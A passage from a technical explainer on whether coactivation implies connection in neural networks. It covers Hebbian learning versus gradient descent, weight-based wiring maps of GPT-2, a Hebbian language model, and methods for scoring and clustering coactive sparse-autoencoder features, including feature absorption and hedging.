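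The mathematics supports a limited version of this idea. Two neurons that follow Oja's rule and receive the same inputs will learn the same component, apart from its sign, from almost any starting weights. But the inputs must be on the same scale. If a second learner sees the same four sentences but its football unit fires ten times as strongly, its neuron will end up with weights of about −0.05 on each court unit and 1.00 on the football unit. It will have learned "football", whereas the first neuron learned "courts as opposed to football". Learners therefore seem to need similar senses as well as a similar rule to agree about concepts.

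It would also need an AI that learns by such a rule, and current language models don't.

### What gradient descent does instead

Gradient descent changes each weight in whatever direction reduces the network's error. Take a layer with input x and output h = Wx, before any nonlinear function, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Then −g is the direction in which the output should move to lower the loss. With a step size η, the two rules are

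Hebb: ΔW = η h xᵀ

Gradient descent: ΔW = −η g xᵀ

Hebb's rule and gradient descent both change a weight in proportion to the activity of the input. Hebb's rule multiplies that activity by the output, while gradient descent, when the loss is half the squared error, multiplies it by the correct output minus the actual output. Suppose an input of 1 produces an output of 0.8 when the correct output was 0.5. With a learning rate of η, Hebb's rule strengthens the weight by 0.8η, but gradient descent weakens it by 0.3η, even though the two units fired together. If the output had been correct, gradient descent would have left the weight unchanged, however active both units were.

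Most training recipes also include weight decay, which subtracts a small multiple of W at every step. Training reaches a stationary point when the average update is zero:

E[−g xᵀ] = λW

where E is the average over inputs and λ is the strength of the decay. This looks a lot like the balance point of the Hebbian neuron, ρw = ⟨yx⟩, and the difference between them is instructive. A Hebbian weight records how far the input is active together with the output. A weight in the stationary network records how far the input is active on occasions when more output would have reduced the error.

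Still, the two quantities are connected. If we multiply both sides on the right by Wᵀ and add up the diagonal entries, we get

E[−g·Wx] = λ‖W‖²

The right-hand side is positive unless the weights are all zero or there is no decay. So, on average, the learning signal −g points along the output that the layer already produces, much as in Hebb's rule. This happens because decay keeps shrinking the weights, and with them the outputs, so the learning signal has to keep pushing the outputs back up.

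Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, worked out this argument and tested it. They also compared the average learning signal with the average Hebbian update. If the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, then at a stationary point

E[−g xᵀ] · E[h xᵀ] = λ E‖h‖²

which is again positive. No step in the derivation uses the fact that g is a gradient. Any learning signal at all should therefore look somewhat Hebbian once it is in balance with weight decay.

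To check this, they trained small networks to imitate the outputs of another network with random weights, and measured the cosine between the learning signal and the Hebbian update at the end of training. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. They did this with plain gradient descent, with its popular variant Adam, and with a "learning signal" from which nothing can be learned, because it was just the output of a random network with its sign chosen according to a target size for the weights.

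| Network | Learning signal | No decay | Decay 0.00005 | Decay 0.0005 | Decay 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | Gradient descent | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Simple layered network | Adam | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.66 | weights collapsed |
| Simple layered network | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | Gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | Adam | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 | weights collapsed |
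| Transformer | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The trend continued in networks that classified small photographs. The most telling result came from the random signal, which reached a cosine of 0.50 in the simple network even though the network was learning nothing. Koplow and colleagues were mainly addressing neuroscientists, who often treat Hebbian-looking changes at synapses as evidence that the brain doesn't use anything like gradient descent. If almost any rule can look Hebbian, that evidence is weaker than it seems.

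It would be a mistake to conclude that gradient descent is secretly Hebbian. When the researchers trained a network with Oja's rule on the same photographs, it performed poorly, and its learning signal did not line up with that of gradient descent. The argument also assumes that training is close to a stationary point, and noise can reverse the effect. For a single linear neuron with target t, suppose that random noise of variance σ² disturbs each weight around its value v. The average product of the learning signal and the Hebbian update is then

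−‖x‖² [(v·x)² + σ²‖x‖² − (v·x)t]

which is negative whenever σ² is large enough. Noise inflates the output at random, the learning signal corrects for it, and so the signal points against the output. With both noise and decay present, the theory puts the boundary between Hebbian and anti-Hebbian behaviour where λ is proportional to σ², and simulations of a small network matched this.

The pattern is less consistent in larger networks, where Koplow and colleagues often saw strong anti-Hebbian alignment in some or all layers, even with a lot of weight decay. They have no theory of when this happens, but they suspect that these networks were not close enough to a stationary point. All their models were tiny compared with current language models. In the regression experiments where they varied noise and decay, the networks that did best on new data had an alignment near zero, so Hebbian-looking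 updates weren't a sign of good learning.

Another reason this result gives the heuristic little support is that the alignment concerns only one of two opposing forces. At the stationary point, weight decay exactly cancels the Hebbian-looking signal, so the weights stay constant on average. The alignment doesn't imply that coactive units end up strongly connected, which has to be checked in the weights of a trained model.

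### Wires between the neurons of GPT-2

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for the smallest version of GPT-2. Neurons in different layers communicate only through the residual stream, but each neuron reads in one direction, r, and writes in one direction, o. If an earlier neuron A writes in nearly the direction that a later neuron B reads, then A's output goes more or less straight into B's input. The measure is the size of the cosine between the two directions:

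|cos(o_A, r_B)| = |o_A · r_B| / (‖o_A‖ ‖r_B‖)

Wang calls the pair a wire if this is at least 0.5. GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 pairs in which one neuron is in an earlier layer than the other, and 2,066 of them are wires. That is far more than chance would produce, because random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.036. Among that many random pairs, one would expect none above 0.5 and about 14 above 0.2, while the trained model has 140,927 above 0.2.

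The wired neurons also fire together more than others do. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between their activities was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is direct evidence that wiring and firing are associated in a network that never followed Hebb's rule. The association isn't surprising, because a neuron that writes into another's input ought to affect its activity.

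The correlation of 0.31 is an absolute value, so it includes pairs in which one neuron tends to be active when the other is not. The definition of a wire also ignores sign, and through a wire with a negative cosine the earlier neuron can suppress the later one. The effect is also modest, since a correlation of 0.31 means that one neuron's activity accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the other's.

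More importantly, the heuristic needs the opposite inference. Wang started from wires and found coactivation, whereas an interpretability researcher starts from coactivation and would like to conclude that there is a wire. That conclusion depends on how rare wires are. By the definition of a median, about 1,033 of the 2,066 wires have an absolute correlation of 0.31 or more. Suppose that only one in 10,000 of the other pairs reaches the same level, whether because some third factor drives both neurons or for any other reason. That would still be about 62,000 pairs, and the share of strongly correlated pairs that are wires would be

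1,033 / (1,033 + 62,285) ≈ 1.6%

For a strongly correlated pair to have an even chance of being wired, fewer than about one in 600,000 unwired pairs could be that strongly correlated. We can't tell from the median correlation of 0.03 how many random pairs reach that level, but a rate that low would be remarkable in a model with thousands of neurons that respond to overlapping topics. Loosening the definition of a wire to a threshold of 0.2 helps only a little, because just one pair in 4,400 would then count as wired.

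Some coactive pairs can't be wired together. Neurons in the same layer all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so none can feed another on the same token. GPT-2 small has about 57 million same-layer pairs. The two court units in the table could easily be one of these pairs, in which case they would fire on exactly the same sentences without any path between them.

The measurement also can't establish whether the coactivation or the wiring came first. A test of the slogan would follow pairs of neurons through training to see whether those that were coactive early on became wired together later. Wang followed the weights of two Pythia models through training and found that strong couplings between attention heads appeared within the first thousand steps, whereas a random network has none beyond chance. But the correlations between neurons come from the finished GPT-2.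 They would look the same if gradient descent had formed the wiring for some other reason and the wiring had then produced the coactivation.

### Do the connections matter?

The map shows which units could communicate, and a path in the weights may carry little on any given input. For attention heads, Wang tested whether the paths matter. A head reads and writes through matrices instead of single directions, so the coupling between two heads is

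‖RM‖ / (‖R‖ ‖M‖)

where M is the matrix through which the earlier head writes, R is the one through which the later head reads, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For neurons this reduces to the cosine above. An algorithm that looks for densely linked communities sorted most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into five groups, using only the weights.

One group of 30 contained all five of the model's main induction heads. These heads let a model continue a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. When Wang froze the outputs of the whole group at their averages, the model lost 94.7% of its advantage on repeated text. Freezing random sets of heads, matched for size and layer, removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%, so the group found from the weights also included other heads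 that could partly take over their work.

The same experiment gave similar results in several other models, but some of those results are less convincing. In GPT-2 large, the group included a quarter of all heads, and random groups of that size removed about a fifth of the ability. In GPT-Neo, random groups matched by layer did almost as much damage as the chosen one, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

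The evidence for neurons is more limited. Wang ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly they write into the five induction heads and froze the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of them. This removed 19.5% of the copying ability, while freezing matched random neurons removed 0.1%. Freezing only the top 100 removed less than 1%. So the weights can be used to find neurons that contribute to copying, but the contribution is spread over hundreds of them. This experiment tested connections from neurons to heads. Nobody has yet tested the 2,066 wires between neurons in the same way, and Wang acknowledges that the neuron-level part of the map is largely untested.

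### A language model with Hebbian synapses

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Pathway, introduces BDH, a language model architecture with Hebb's rule built in. BDH has two sets of connections. The first is learned by ordinary gradient methods and stays fixed after training, like the weights of a transformer. The second, σ, starts at zero and changes while the model reads. If neuron i fires and neuron j fires just afterwards, the synapse σ(i, j) grows by the product of their activities, and older contributions fade.

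In the simplest version, where everything fades by a factor u at each token, the update is

σ_t = u(σ_{t−1} + y_t x_tᵀ)

where y_t holds the activities of the neurons that fire first and x_t those of the neurons that fire next. Setting the average change to zero gives σ = E[y xᵀ] · u/(1 − u). This is the result for the recurrent circuit over again, with coactivation divided by a decay rate, except that y and x come from successive steps. As a result σ(i, j) and σ(j, i) can differ, and the synapse has a direction.

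That direction shows the order of firing and, at most, that one neuron's firing predicts another's. Kosowski and colleagues point out that a synapse grows when one neuron fires right after another "even if there was no direct causality between the two". They note that the arrows would come closer to representing causal effects if the model allowed Hebbian synapses only where a fixed connection already ran from the neuron that fires first to the one that fires next.

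The strengthened synapses then influence what the model does next. If we ignore the fading, σ is the sum of y_s x_sᵀ over all earlier tokens s, and applying it to the current activity gives

σx_t = Σ_s y_s (x_s · x_t)

The model compares its present state with each earlier one and retrieves what was active at the most similar moments. This is a form of attention, so in BDH a Hebbian memory and an attention mechanism are the same computation. The version that the researchers trained works on the same principle, but it rotates the stored activities as well as letting them fade, and it keeps σ in compressed form. With 10 million to 1 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, it performed about as well as transformers of GPT-2's design on language and translation tasks.

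In BDH, units that fire together do wire together, so it is possible to test whether the resulting connections mean anything. The researchers trained a model to translate proceedings of the European Parliament, then searched σ for synapses whose strength separated sentences about a concept from other sentences. They found one for currencies and one for countries. The currency synapse grew stronger at both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling".

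To check this, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention any currency. The currency sentence had the higher value in about 95% of the 2,500 possible pairs with one sentence from each set.

This is encouraging for the heuristic, and it is to be expected because only about 5% of the entries in y are active at a time and a synapse changes only if both of its neurons fire in the right order. A synapse can therefore be more selective than either neuron alone. However, the researchers searched for synapses that matched familiar concepts, and they present only a few. Their search doesn't show what share of the strong synapses have a recognisable meaning, and someone grouping neurons by coactivation would need to know this.

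Hebb's rule also explains only part of what this model does. It governs the model's memory of the current text, over a span of up to hundreds of tokens. All of the model's prior knowledge comes from fixed connections learned by gradient descent. Kosowski and colleagues leave open how the short-term memories might pass into long-term storage.

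## How coactivation is measured and turned into groups

To group units by coactivation, researchers must decide when a unit counts as active, how close together two units must fire to count as coactive, how to score each pair, and how to turn the scores into groups. Different choices can produce quite different groups from the same recorded activity.

SAE features are zero on most tokens, so the simplest cut-off for counting a feature as active is zero, which Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Others use a higher cut-off to exclude weak activations. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who studied features from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, required an activation above 1.5 in GPT-2 and counted two features as coactive only if both fired on the same token. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, required an activation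 above 1 but counted two features as coactive if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) gives each feature its own cut-off, records which features are present in each sentence of a textbook, and then combines the sentences into paragraphs, subchapters and chapters.

A longer window favours topics over finer meanings and makes every feature look more common. A feature that fires at random on one token in 1,000 will appear in about 23% of 256-token blocks.

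### Scoring a pair

Suppose we record which features fire on each of a million tokens. Feature A fires on 1,000 tokens, in passages about juries. Feature B fires on 1,000, in passages about verdicts, and both fire on 400. Feature D fires on 500,000 tokens, perhaps because it responds to something grammatical, and fires together with A on 500. Feature E, a broad feature for law, fires on 100,000 tokens, including every token on which A fires.

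Write N for the number of tokens, n_i for the number on which unit i fires, and n_ij for the number on which i and j both fire. Four common scores use nothing else:

Raw count: n_ij

Jaccard index: n_ij / (n_i + n_j − n_ij)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI): log₂[N n_ij / (n_i n_j)]

Phi coefficient: (N n_ij − n_i n_j) / √[n_i (N − n_i) n_j (N − n_j)]

The Jaccard index is the number of tokens on which both units fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed overlap with the overlap expected if the units fired independently. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them, so each extra bit means the ratio doubles. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two columns, one per unit, that record a 1 for each token on which the unit fires and a 0 for every other token. PMI and phi are both 0 when the units fire independently.

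| Score | A and B | A and D | A and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Jaccard | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| PMI (bits) | 8.6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Phi | 0.40 | 0 | 0.09 |

By raw count, D is a closer neighbour of A than B is. But D fires on half of all tokens, and it coincides with half of A's firings, exactly as expected by chance. PMI and phi therefore give the pair a score of 0. A and B coincide on 400 tokens, when only one would be expected by chance.

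Unit A never fires without unit E, so the two are as closely linked as their frequencies allow. Their Jaccard and phi scores are still low because E usually fires without A. These scores are good at finding units that fire on nearly the same tokens, but they undervalue the link between a narrow meaning and a broad one that contains it.

Li and colleagues also tried three other scores. The Dice score, 2n_ij / (n_i + n_j), always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides n_ij by the smaller of the two counts. It gives A and E the maximum score of 1, but like the raw count, it wrongly ranks A and D (0.5) above A and B (0.4). The simple matching coefficient is the share of tokens on which both units fire or neither does. It is 0.9988 for A and B, but two unrelated features with the same frequency would score 0.998.

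All these scores ignore how strongly a unit fires. Pearson correlation takes this into account by applying the correlation formula to the activations themselves:

r_ij = Σ_n (x_ni − x̄_i)(x_nj − x̄_j) / √[Σ_n (x_ni − x̄_i)² · Σ_n (x_nj − x̄_j)²]

where x_ni is the activation of unit i on token n and x̄_i is its average. If every activation is 0 or 1, r equals phi, so A and B have a correlation of 0.40. Now suppose that on one of their 400 shared tokens both activations are 100 instead of 1. The correlation jumps to 0.95. If A alone had fired at 100, on a token where B was silent, the correlation would have dropped to 0.12. One token in a million can thus decide whether Pearson correlation makes the two features close neighbours.

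### Very frequent and very rare units

Researchers usually remove very frequent features before they build groups. With raw counts, D would otherwise be near the top of every other feature's list of partners. Bhalla and colleagues say that features that fire everywhere tend to dominate raw coactivation.

PMI and phi correct for frequency, but frequent features can still distort the groups if researchers link pairs by statistical significance. Suppose D coincided with A on 600 tokens instead of the 500 expected by chance. That excess is about six standard deviations, so it would pass almost any significance test, yet PMI would be only 0.26 bits and phi less than 0.01. A feature that fires on half of all tokens could have thousands of these real but almost meaningless links, which would group units that have nothing else in common.

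Clarke and colleagues found two versions of this problem. The features with the most partners seemed to encode a token's position in the text. In Gemma-2-2B, many features fired together on the special marker that opens each text, which created strong coactivation unrelated to the text's content. The researchers ignored activity on such markers when they counted pairs for that model.

The cutoff is a matter of judgment. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, compare features by the tokens that appear around their firings, and they keep any feature active on between 0.1% and 98% of tokens. That range would include D. A stricter limit would exclude it, but a limit such as 5% would also exclude E, which is a good feature for law.

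Very rare features are a problem for the opposite reason. If two features each fire once in a million tokens and happen to do so on the same token, their PMI is 19.9 bits and their phi and Jaccard are both 1. That single token is enough for them to beat A and B on every score except the raw count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) discards features active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples for this reason.

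Wide SAEs have many rare features. Clarke and colleagues found that the average number of features active on a token in GPT-2 levelled off at around 30 as they increased SAE width to 49,152 features. In the widest SAE, two features of average frequency would both be active on the same token by chance less than once in two million tokens. Even a handful of shared tokens is therefore far more than chance would predict, but finding none is almost no evidence that two features coactivate less often than chance.

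### Holding the other units fixed

Two units can be coactive only because each is coactive with a third. Suppose that "judge" and "jury" features each have a correlation of 0.6 with a "trial" feature and are otherwise unrelated. They will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. The partial correlation removes what the third unit accounts for:

r_ij·k = (r_ij − r_ik r_jk) / √[(1 − r_ik²)(1 − r_jk²)]

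Here the numerator is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, so the link between "judge" and "jury" disappears. To hold every other unit fixed at once, we can invert the covariance matrix. If the activations follow a joint normal distribution, a zero entry in the inverse means that the two corresponding units are independent given all the others.

SAE features are nothing like normally distributed, because most of their values are zero and none are negative. Bhalla and colleagues therefore reduce each feature to on or off and fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It assigns every pattern of activity a probability

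p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

where s_i is 1 if unit i is active and −1 if it isn't. The number h_i accounts for how often unit i fires, and the coupling J_ij for its link with unit j. If we hold every unit except i fixed, the model gives

ln[P(s_i = 1) / P(s_i = −1)] = 2h_i + 2 Σ_{j≠i} J_ij s_j

Switching j on changes s_j from −1 to 1, which raises the log odds that i is active by 4J_ij. If J_ij is zero, knowing whether j is active doesn't help predict i once we know the states of all the other features. In a model with no other features, the coupling would be 1.75 between A and B and 0 between A and D.

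Fitting an Ising model exactly requires summing over every possible pattern of activity, and even 512 features have 2⁵¹² patterns, so researchers instead fit the couplings by predicting each unit from the others. Neuroscientists have used Ising models on recorded spikes since at least 2006. Bhalla and colleagues recount that one group found that year that pairwise couplings accounted for most of the correlations in populations of living neurons.

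Two features can be related even when their coupling is negative. Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts whose values have an order, such as temperatures, colours and days of the week. In the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and different SAE features cover different parts of it. Features for Monday and Tuesday seldom fire on the same token, so their coupling is negative. If researchers group features by the size of the coupling and ignore its sign, the two can still be in the same group.

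This is another way to get from coactivation data to similarity, since words that can replace each other, such as "north" and "south", often exclude each other on any one token. However, it only works for features that fire often enough that we would expect to see them coincide by chance. A and B would coincide by chance on only one token in a million, so we would have learned very little if they had never coincided.

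Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known structure. They built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, mixed four of them into each data point, and trained SAEs with 512 features on the mixtures. The couplings formed blocks that matched the true shapes, most cleanly when the SAE could use about 8 to 16 features per data point. With fewer features, different shapes shared them, and with more, a single shape split into several blocks.

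For Llama, the researchers took three features each for colours, days and temperature, and tested how well five measures sorted the nine features into those groups. The measures were Ising couplings, conditional probability (how often one feature fires given that the other does), Pearson correlation, PMI, and the angle between the features' decoder directions. Ising couplings and conditional probability gave the clearest groups, while Pearson correlation and the decoder angle failed. The test used very few features, and the researchers judged the result from a picture of the scores. It is also unclear whether the Ising model is worth the extra work, since conditional probability did well and needs only a count and a division.

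Bhalla and colleagues hope the couplings will separate features that jointly represent one concept from features whose concepts merely tend to appear together, but the couplings can do this only when other recorded features account for the concepts appearing together. If no other recorded features account for the link between "doctor" and "hospital", for example, the coupling will be positive, just as it would be for two parts of one concept.

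Nodewise LASSO is a simpler way to hold the other units fixed. For each unit i, it looks for weights β_ij that predict the unit's activation from those of the others while minimising

Σ_n (x_ni − Σ_{j≠i} β_ij x_nj)² + λ Σ_{j≠i} |β_ij|

The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the remaining ones become links. If "trial" already predicts "judge", adding "jury" increases the penalty without improving the prediction, so "jury" gets a weight of zero.

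In one experiment, a researcher applied this to an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. To save work, the researcher first kept only the most strongly correlated candidates for each feature, then kept a link only if each feature helped to predict the other. They repeated this 30 times on fresh random samples and matched these runs with 30 control runs on activations shuffled to destroy any real link.

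| Repeats in which a link appeared | Links found | Links expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Links that appeared in only one repeat were no more common than expected by chance, and roughly half the links in a typical single run were probably noise. The 302 links that appeared in every repeat are presumably real, but they involve only 227 features, fewer than one in 500. All the repeats used the same body of text, so they can't show whether the links would appear in a different one.

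### From scores to groups

A table of scores for 24,576 features covers about 302 million pairs, nearly all of which have some small score. The most common way to group the features is to choose a threshold, link every pair that scores above it, and take the connected components. Two features are in the same component if a chain of links, of any length, connects them.

This rule can chain unrelated units together, as in the earlier example of legal citations and Korean text. Chance links can do this on a much larger scale. In a large network with links placed at random, a giant component appears once units average more than one link each. At an average of two links, it contains about 80% of all units. With 24,576 features, each feature averages two false links if about one pair in 12,000 is falsely linked. A threshold that wrongly links 0.01% of unrelated pairs would thus merge most of the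 features into one group.

Clarke and colleagues kept groups to a manageable size by searching for the lowest threshold at which no component had more than 200 features. But that threshold depends on the one chain of linked features that is hardest to break up, and it may be too strict for the rest of the SAE. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* keeps each feature's strongest partners instead of applying a single threshold. Features with weak scores therefore get links too, though some of those links may mean little.

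Spectral clustering groups units using both the pattern and the strength of their links. It starts with a table S of nonnegative scores, adds up each unit's scores to get d_i, and divides each entry S_ij by √(d_i d_j) so that well-connected units don't dominate. It then computes the k eigenvectors of the new table that have the largest eigenvalues. Each unit has one entry in each eigenvector, and these k numbers serve as its coordinates. Units with similar partners end up near each other, and an ordinary clustering algorithm divides the units into k groups.

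In a hypothetical example with ten legal units and ten Korean units, every pair within each set has a score of 0.5, and one legal unit has a score of 0.6 with one Korean unit. Any threshold high enough to remove the false link between the sets also removes every link within them. Spectral clustering with k = 2 separates the sets easily because it approximately favors divisions that cut little of the total score on either side, and the false link is only 0.6 out of a total of 45.6 on each side. However, the researcher must choose k in advance, and the method assigns every unit to a group, even if the unit belongs with nothing.

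Bhalla and colleagues used a third method, Louvain community detection, on the absolute values of their couplings. It searches for groups whose units are more connected to each other than their overall connectivity would predict, and the number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance.

### What the groups look like

The threshold used by Clarke and colleagues left many features isolated. Others formed small clusters with an obvious theme, such as months of the year, the uses of the word "how", or the position of a character in a web address. In many of the best examples, a few features combine to cover a range of meanings. In Gemma-2-2B, one cluster fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It has a feature for "some of" and another for "all of", and both are active on phrases in between. The "some of" feature is stronger on "many of", and the "all of" feature is stronger on "almost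 all of".

A cluster for days of the week in GPT-2 has eight features. Seven of them each fire on one day, so they aren't coactive with one another. They are in the same component because each is coactive with the eighth, which fires alongside any of them when the day's name has no space before it. Viewed alone, the eighth looks like a second feature for Tuesday. The algorithm linked seven interchangeable meanings through a shared partner, and it would link unrelated meanings the same way. A similar cluster for months lacks May because the SAE's feature for May isn't coactive enough with the others.

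A cluster of number words in Gemma likewise includes "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the model's activations that marks number words. The SAE feature closest to that direction was the feature for "one", even though it almost never fired with the rest of the cluster. The clustering algorithm was therefore correct to leave it out, since it groups features by coactivation.

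These examples are a selection. For Gemma, the researchers searched clusters of five to seven features for ones they could interpret, and they found Gemma's clusters generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's. They don't report what share of the clusters make sense, and one would need to know that before trusting a cluster nobody had inspected.

Clarke and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths. In GPT-2, they used seven SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 features. Wider SAEs had smaller clusters, a smaller share of features in any cluster (though this levelled off), and fewer pairs that coincided more often than independence would predict. The researchers suggest that a small SAE has to combine a feature for "red" with one for "circle", while a large one has room for a "red circle" feature. Each SAE was clustered with a different threshold, which may affect the comparison of cluster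 sizes. But the comparison of pairs with chance doesn't use that threshold, and it also suggests that wider SAEs have less coactivation.

Most features in a wide SAE therefore coactivate strongly with few others on the same token. Even so, Clarke and colleagues found that some pairs coactivated more often than statistically independent features would, and others less often.

The strictest LASSO graph has a similar shape. Its 227 features form one connected component of 98 features, a few medium-sized components, and many tiny ones made up mostly of near-duplicates. One medium-sized component covers possessive pronouns, another covers forms of "to be", and a third covers "which", "who" and "that" before a verb. These three group features by grammar more than by topic. The large component splits into less tidy communities, many of which contain a feature that doesn't fit.

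Using 256-token blocks, Li and colleagues got much larger groups, which they call lobes. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B, counted coactivation among some 16,000 SAE features from layer 12, and grouped the features by spectral clustering. When they divided the features into two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they used three, the prose group split mainly into features for short messages and dialogue and features for scientific papers. One would expect such broad groups from a window this long. A lobe with thousands of features may correspond to a genre, but it covers far too much to be a semantic neighbourhood.

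### Do coactive features point in the same direction?

Li and colleagues checked their lobes against the features' decoder directions, which they hadn't used to form the lobes. They clustered the features again by the angles between these directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on features left out of its training.

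Agreement in the first test was 954 standard deviations above chance, as measured by shuffling the group labels. In the second test, it was 74 standard deviations above chance, as measured with random directions. Phi gave the best match of the five scores tried, but the group for code and mathematics appeared with all five.

Coactive features tend to lie near each other, at least at the scale of genres. The agreement is too many standard deviations from zero to be an accident. But with 16,000 features, even a loose relationship will be many standard deviations from zero, so that number doesn't measure how close the agreement is.

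At a finer scale, the relationship is much weaker. In the LASSO graph, the strength of a link correlated only weakly with the similarity of the two directions, except among near-duplicates, which had both strong links and similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that comparing directions did not group their nine features for colours, days and temperature. They explain that this is to be expected, because when several features together represent one concept, it is efficient for them to point in different directions so that each adds something the others can't.

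These results are compatible because two features for legal vocabulary can both lie in the broad region for English prose and still be almost perpendicular to each other. A researcher who already has the decoder can learn about genre from its directions alone, but will need the activations to find smaller groups.

### When the features already reflect coactivation

So far we have treated SAE features as given and counted how often they fire together. But the features an SAE learns depend partly on which things tend to occur together in its training data.

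*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two underlying features always occur together, no method based only on reconstructing the activations can reliably separate them. An SAE may merge them into one feature, and researchers would then have no pair of features whose coactivation they could count.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a subtler distortion, feature absorption, which occurs when one underlying feature never appears without another. They found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to fire on tokens starting with S, but not on the word "short". Instead, a separate feature for "short" fired. It pointed partly in the "starts with S" direction and fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction by itself. Ablating it removed much of the model's ability to identify "short"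 as starting with S.

This happens because the SAE is penalised for activity. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and have length 1. To represent the word "short" with two features, the SAE needs an activation of 1 in each, for a total of 2. With one feature that points along the sum of the two directions, it needs a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. The combined feature reconstructs the input just as well with a smaller penalty, so training favours it, and the general "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short".

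Absorption can make two SAE features negatively correlated even when the features they represent occur together. In an experiment by Chanin and colleagues with artificial data, a general "parent" feature occurred in 25% of inputs and a specific "child" feature in 5%, always together with the parent, which gives a phi coefficient of 0.40. The SAE learned one feature that fired for the parent only when the child was absent, and another that fired for the child and represented both. These two never fire together, so their phi is −0.11. A researcher who grouped SAE features by positive coactivation would therefore put the general meaning and its specific case in different groups.

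The same paper found absorption in every SAE it tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Wider SAEs and sparser ones had more of it. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is why the feature for "one" was missing from their cluster of number words. It may also explain part of their result about width, since more absorption in wider SAEs would make their features fire together less often even if the language model represented exactly the same things.

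Narrow SAEs can also mix correlated features together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with room for only one feature on data with two. When the two were independent, it learned the more frequent one and ignored the other. When they were a parent and a child with the same frequencies as before, it learned the parent with some of the child mixed in, at about a quarter of the parent's strength. When the two tended to avoid each other, it mixed in a negative amount of the other feature. A strong enough penalty on activity could prevent the mixing when the correlation was weakly positive, but not for a parent and child or for features that avoided each other.

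The quarter follows almost directly from coactivation. If we leave out the SAE's penalty and nonlinear function, the best single feature is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is also what a neuron learns under Oja's rule. The variances of the parent and child are 0.1875 and 0.0475, and their covariance is 0.0375, so the eigenvector's child component is 0.25 times its parent component. If the covariance were zero, there would be no mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports the same pattern in SAEs that have enough features but may use too few of them at a time. The features mix more when the correlation is stronger and don't mix when there is none.

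To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to an existing SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old features lost any of their component in the directions of the new ones. With Gemma-2-2B, the effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In one case, they added a single feature, which learned to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in that direction was one for the attribute used in such links.

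A feature that has mixed in part of another may respond to the other feature's inputs, which also changes its coactivation with third features. Choosing a different width doesn't solve this, because wider SAEs have less hedging but more absorption. Chanin and colleagues propose an SAE design that balances the two errors. It scored better on most of their tests, but they don't expect it to remove either error completely.

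The design of the SAE can determine whether there is any coactivation to find. Matching pursuit SAEs select features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left unexplained, so two similar features are less likely to fire on the same input. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* applied its method for building graphs from coactivation to such SAEs and usually got an empty graph. Neurons don't have this problem because they are parts of the model itself, not features selected by a second network. For SAE features, a researcher can check whether a group depends on the choice of SAE by looking for it in other SAEs trained on the same activations. In a comparison of this kind, Bhalla and colleagues found that individual features differed a great deal between SAEs, but that the features' overall pattern of activity on inputs about one concept, such as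 the days of the week, was much more consistent.

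## Do coactive groups act together?

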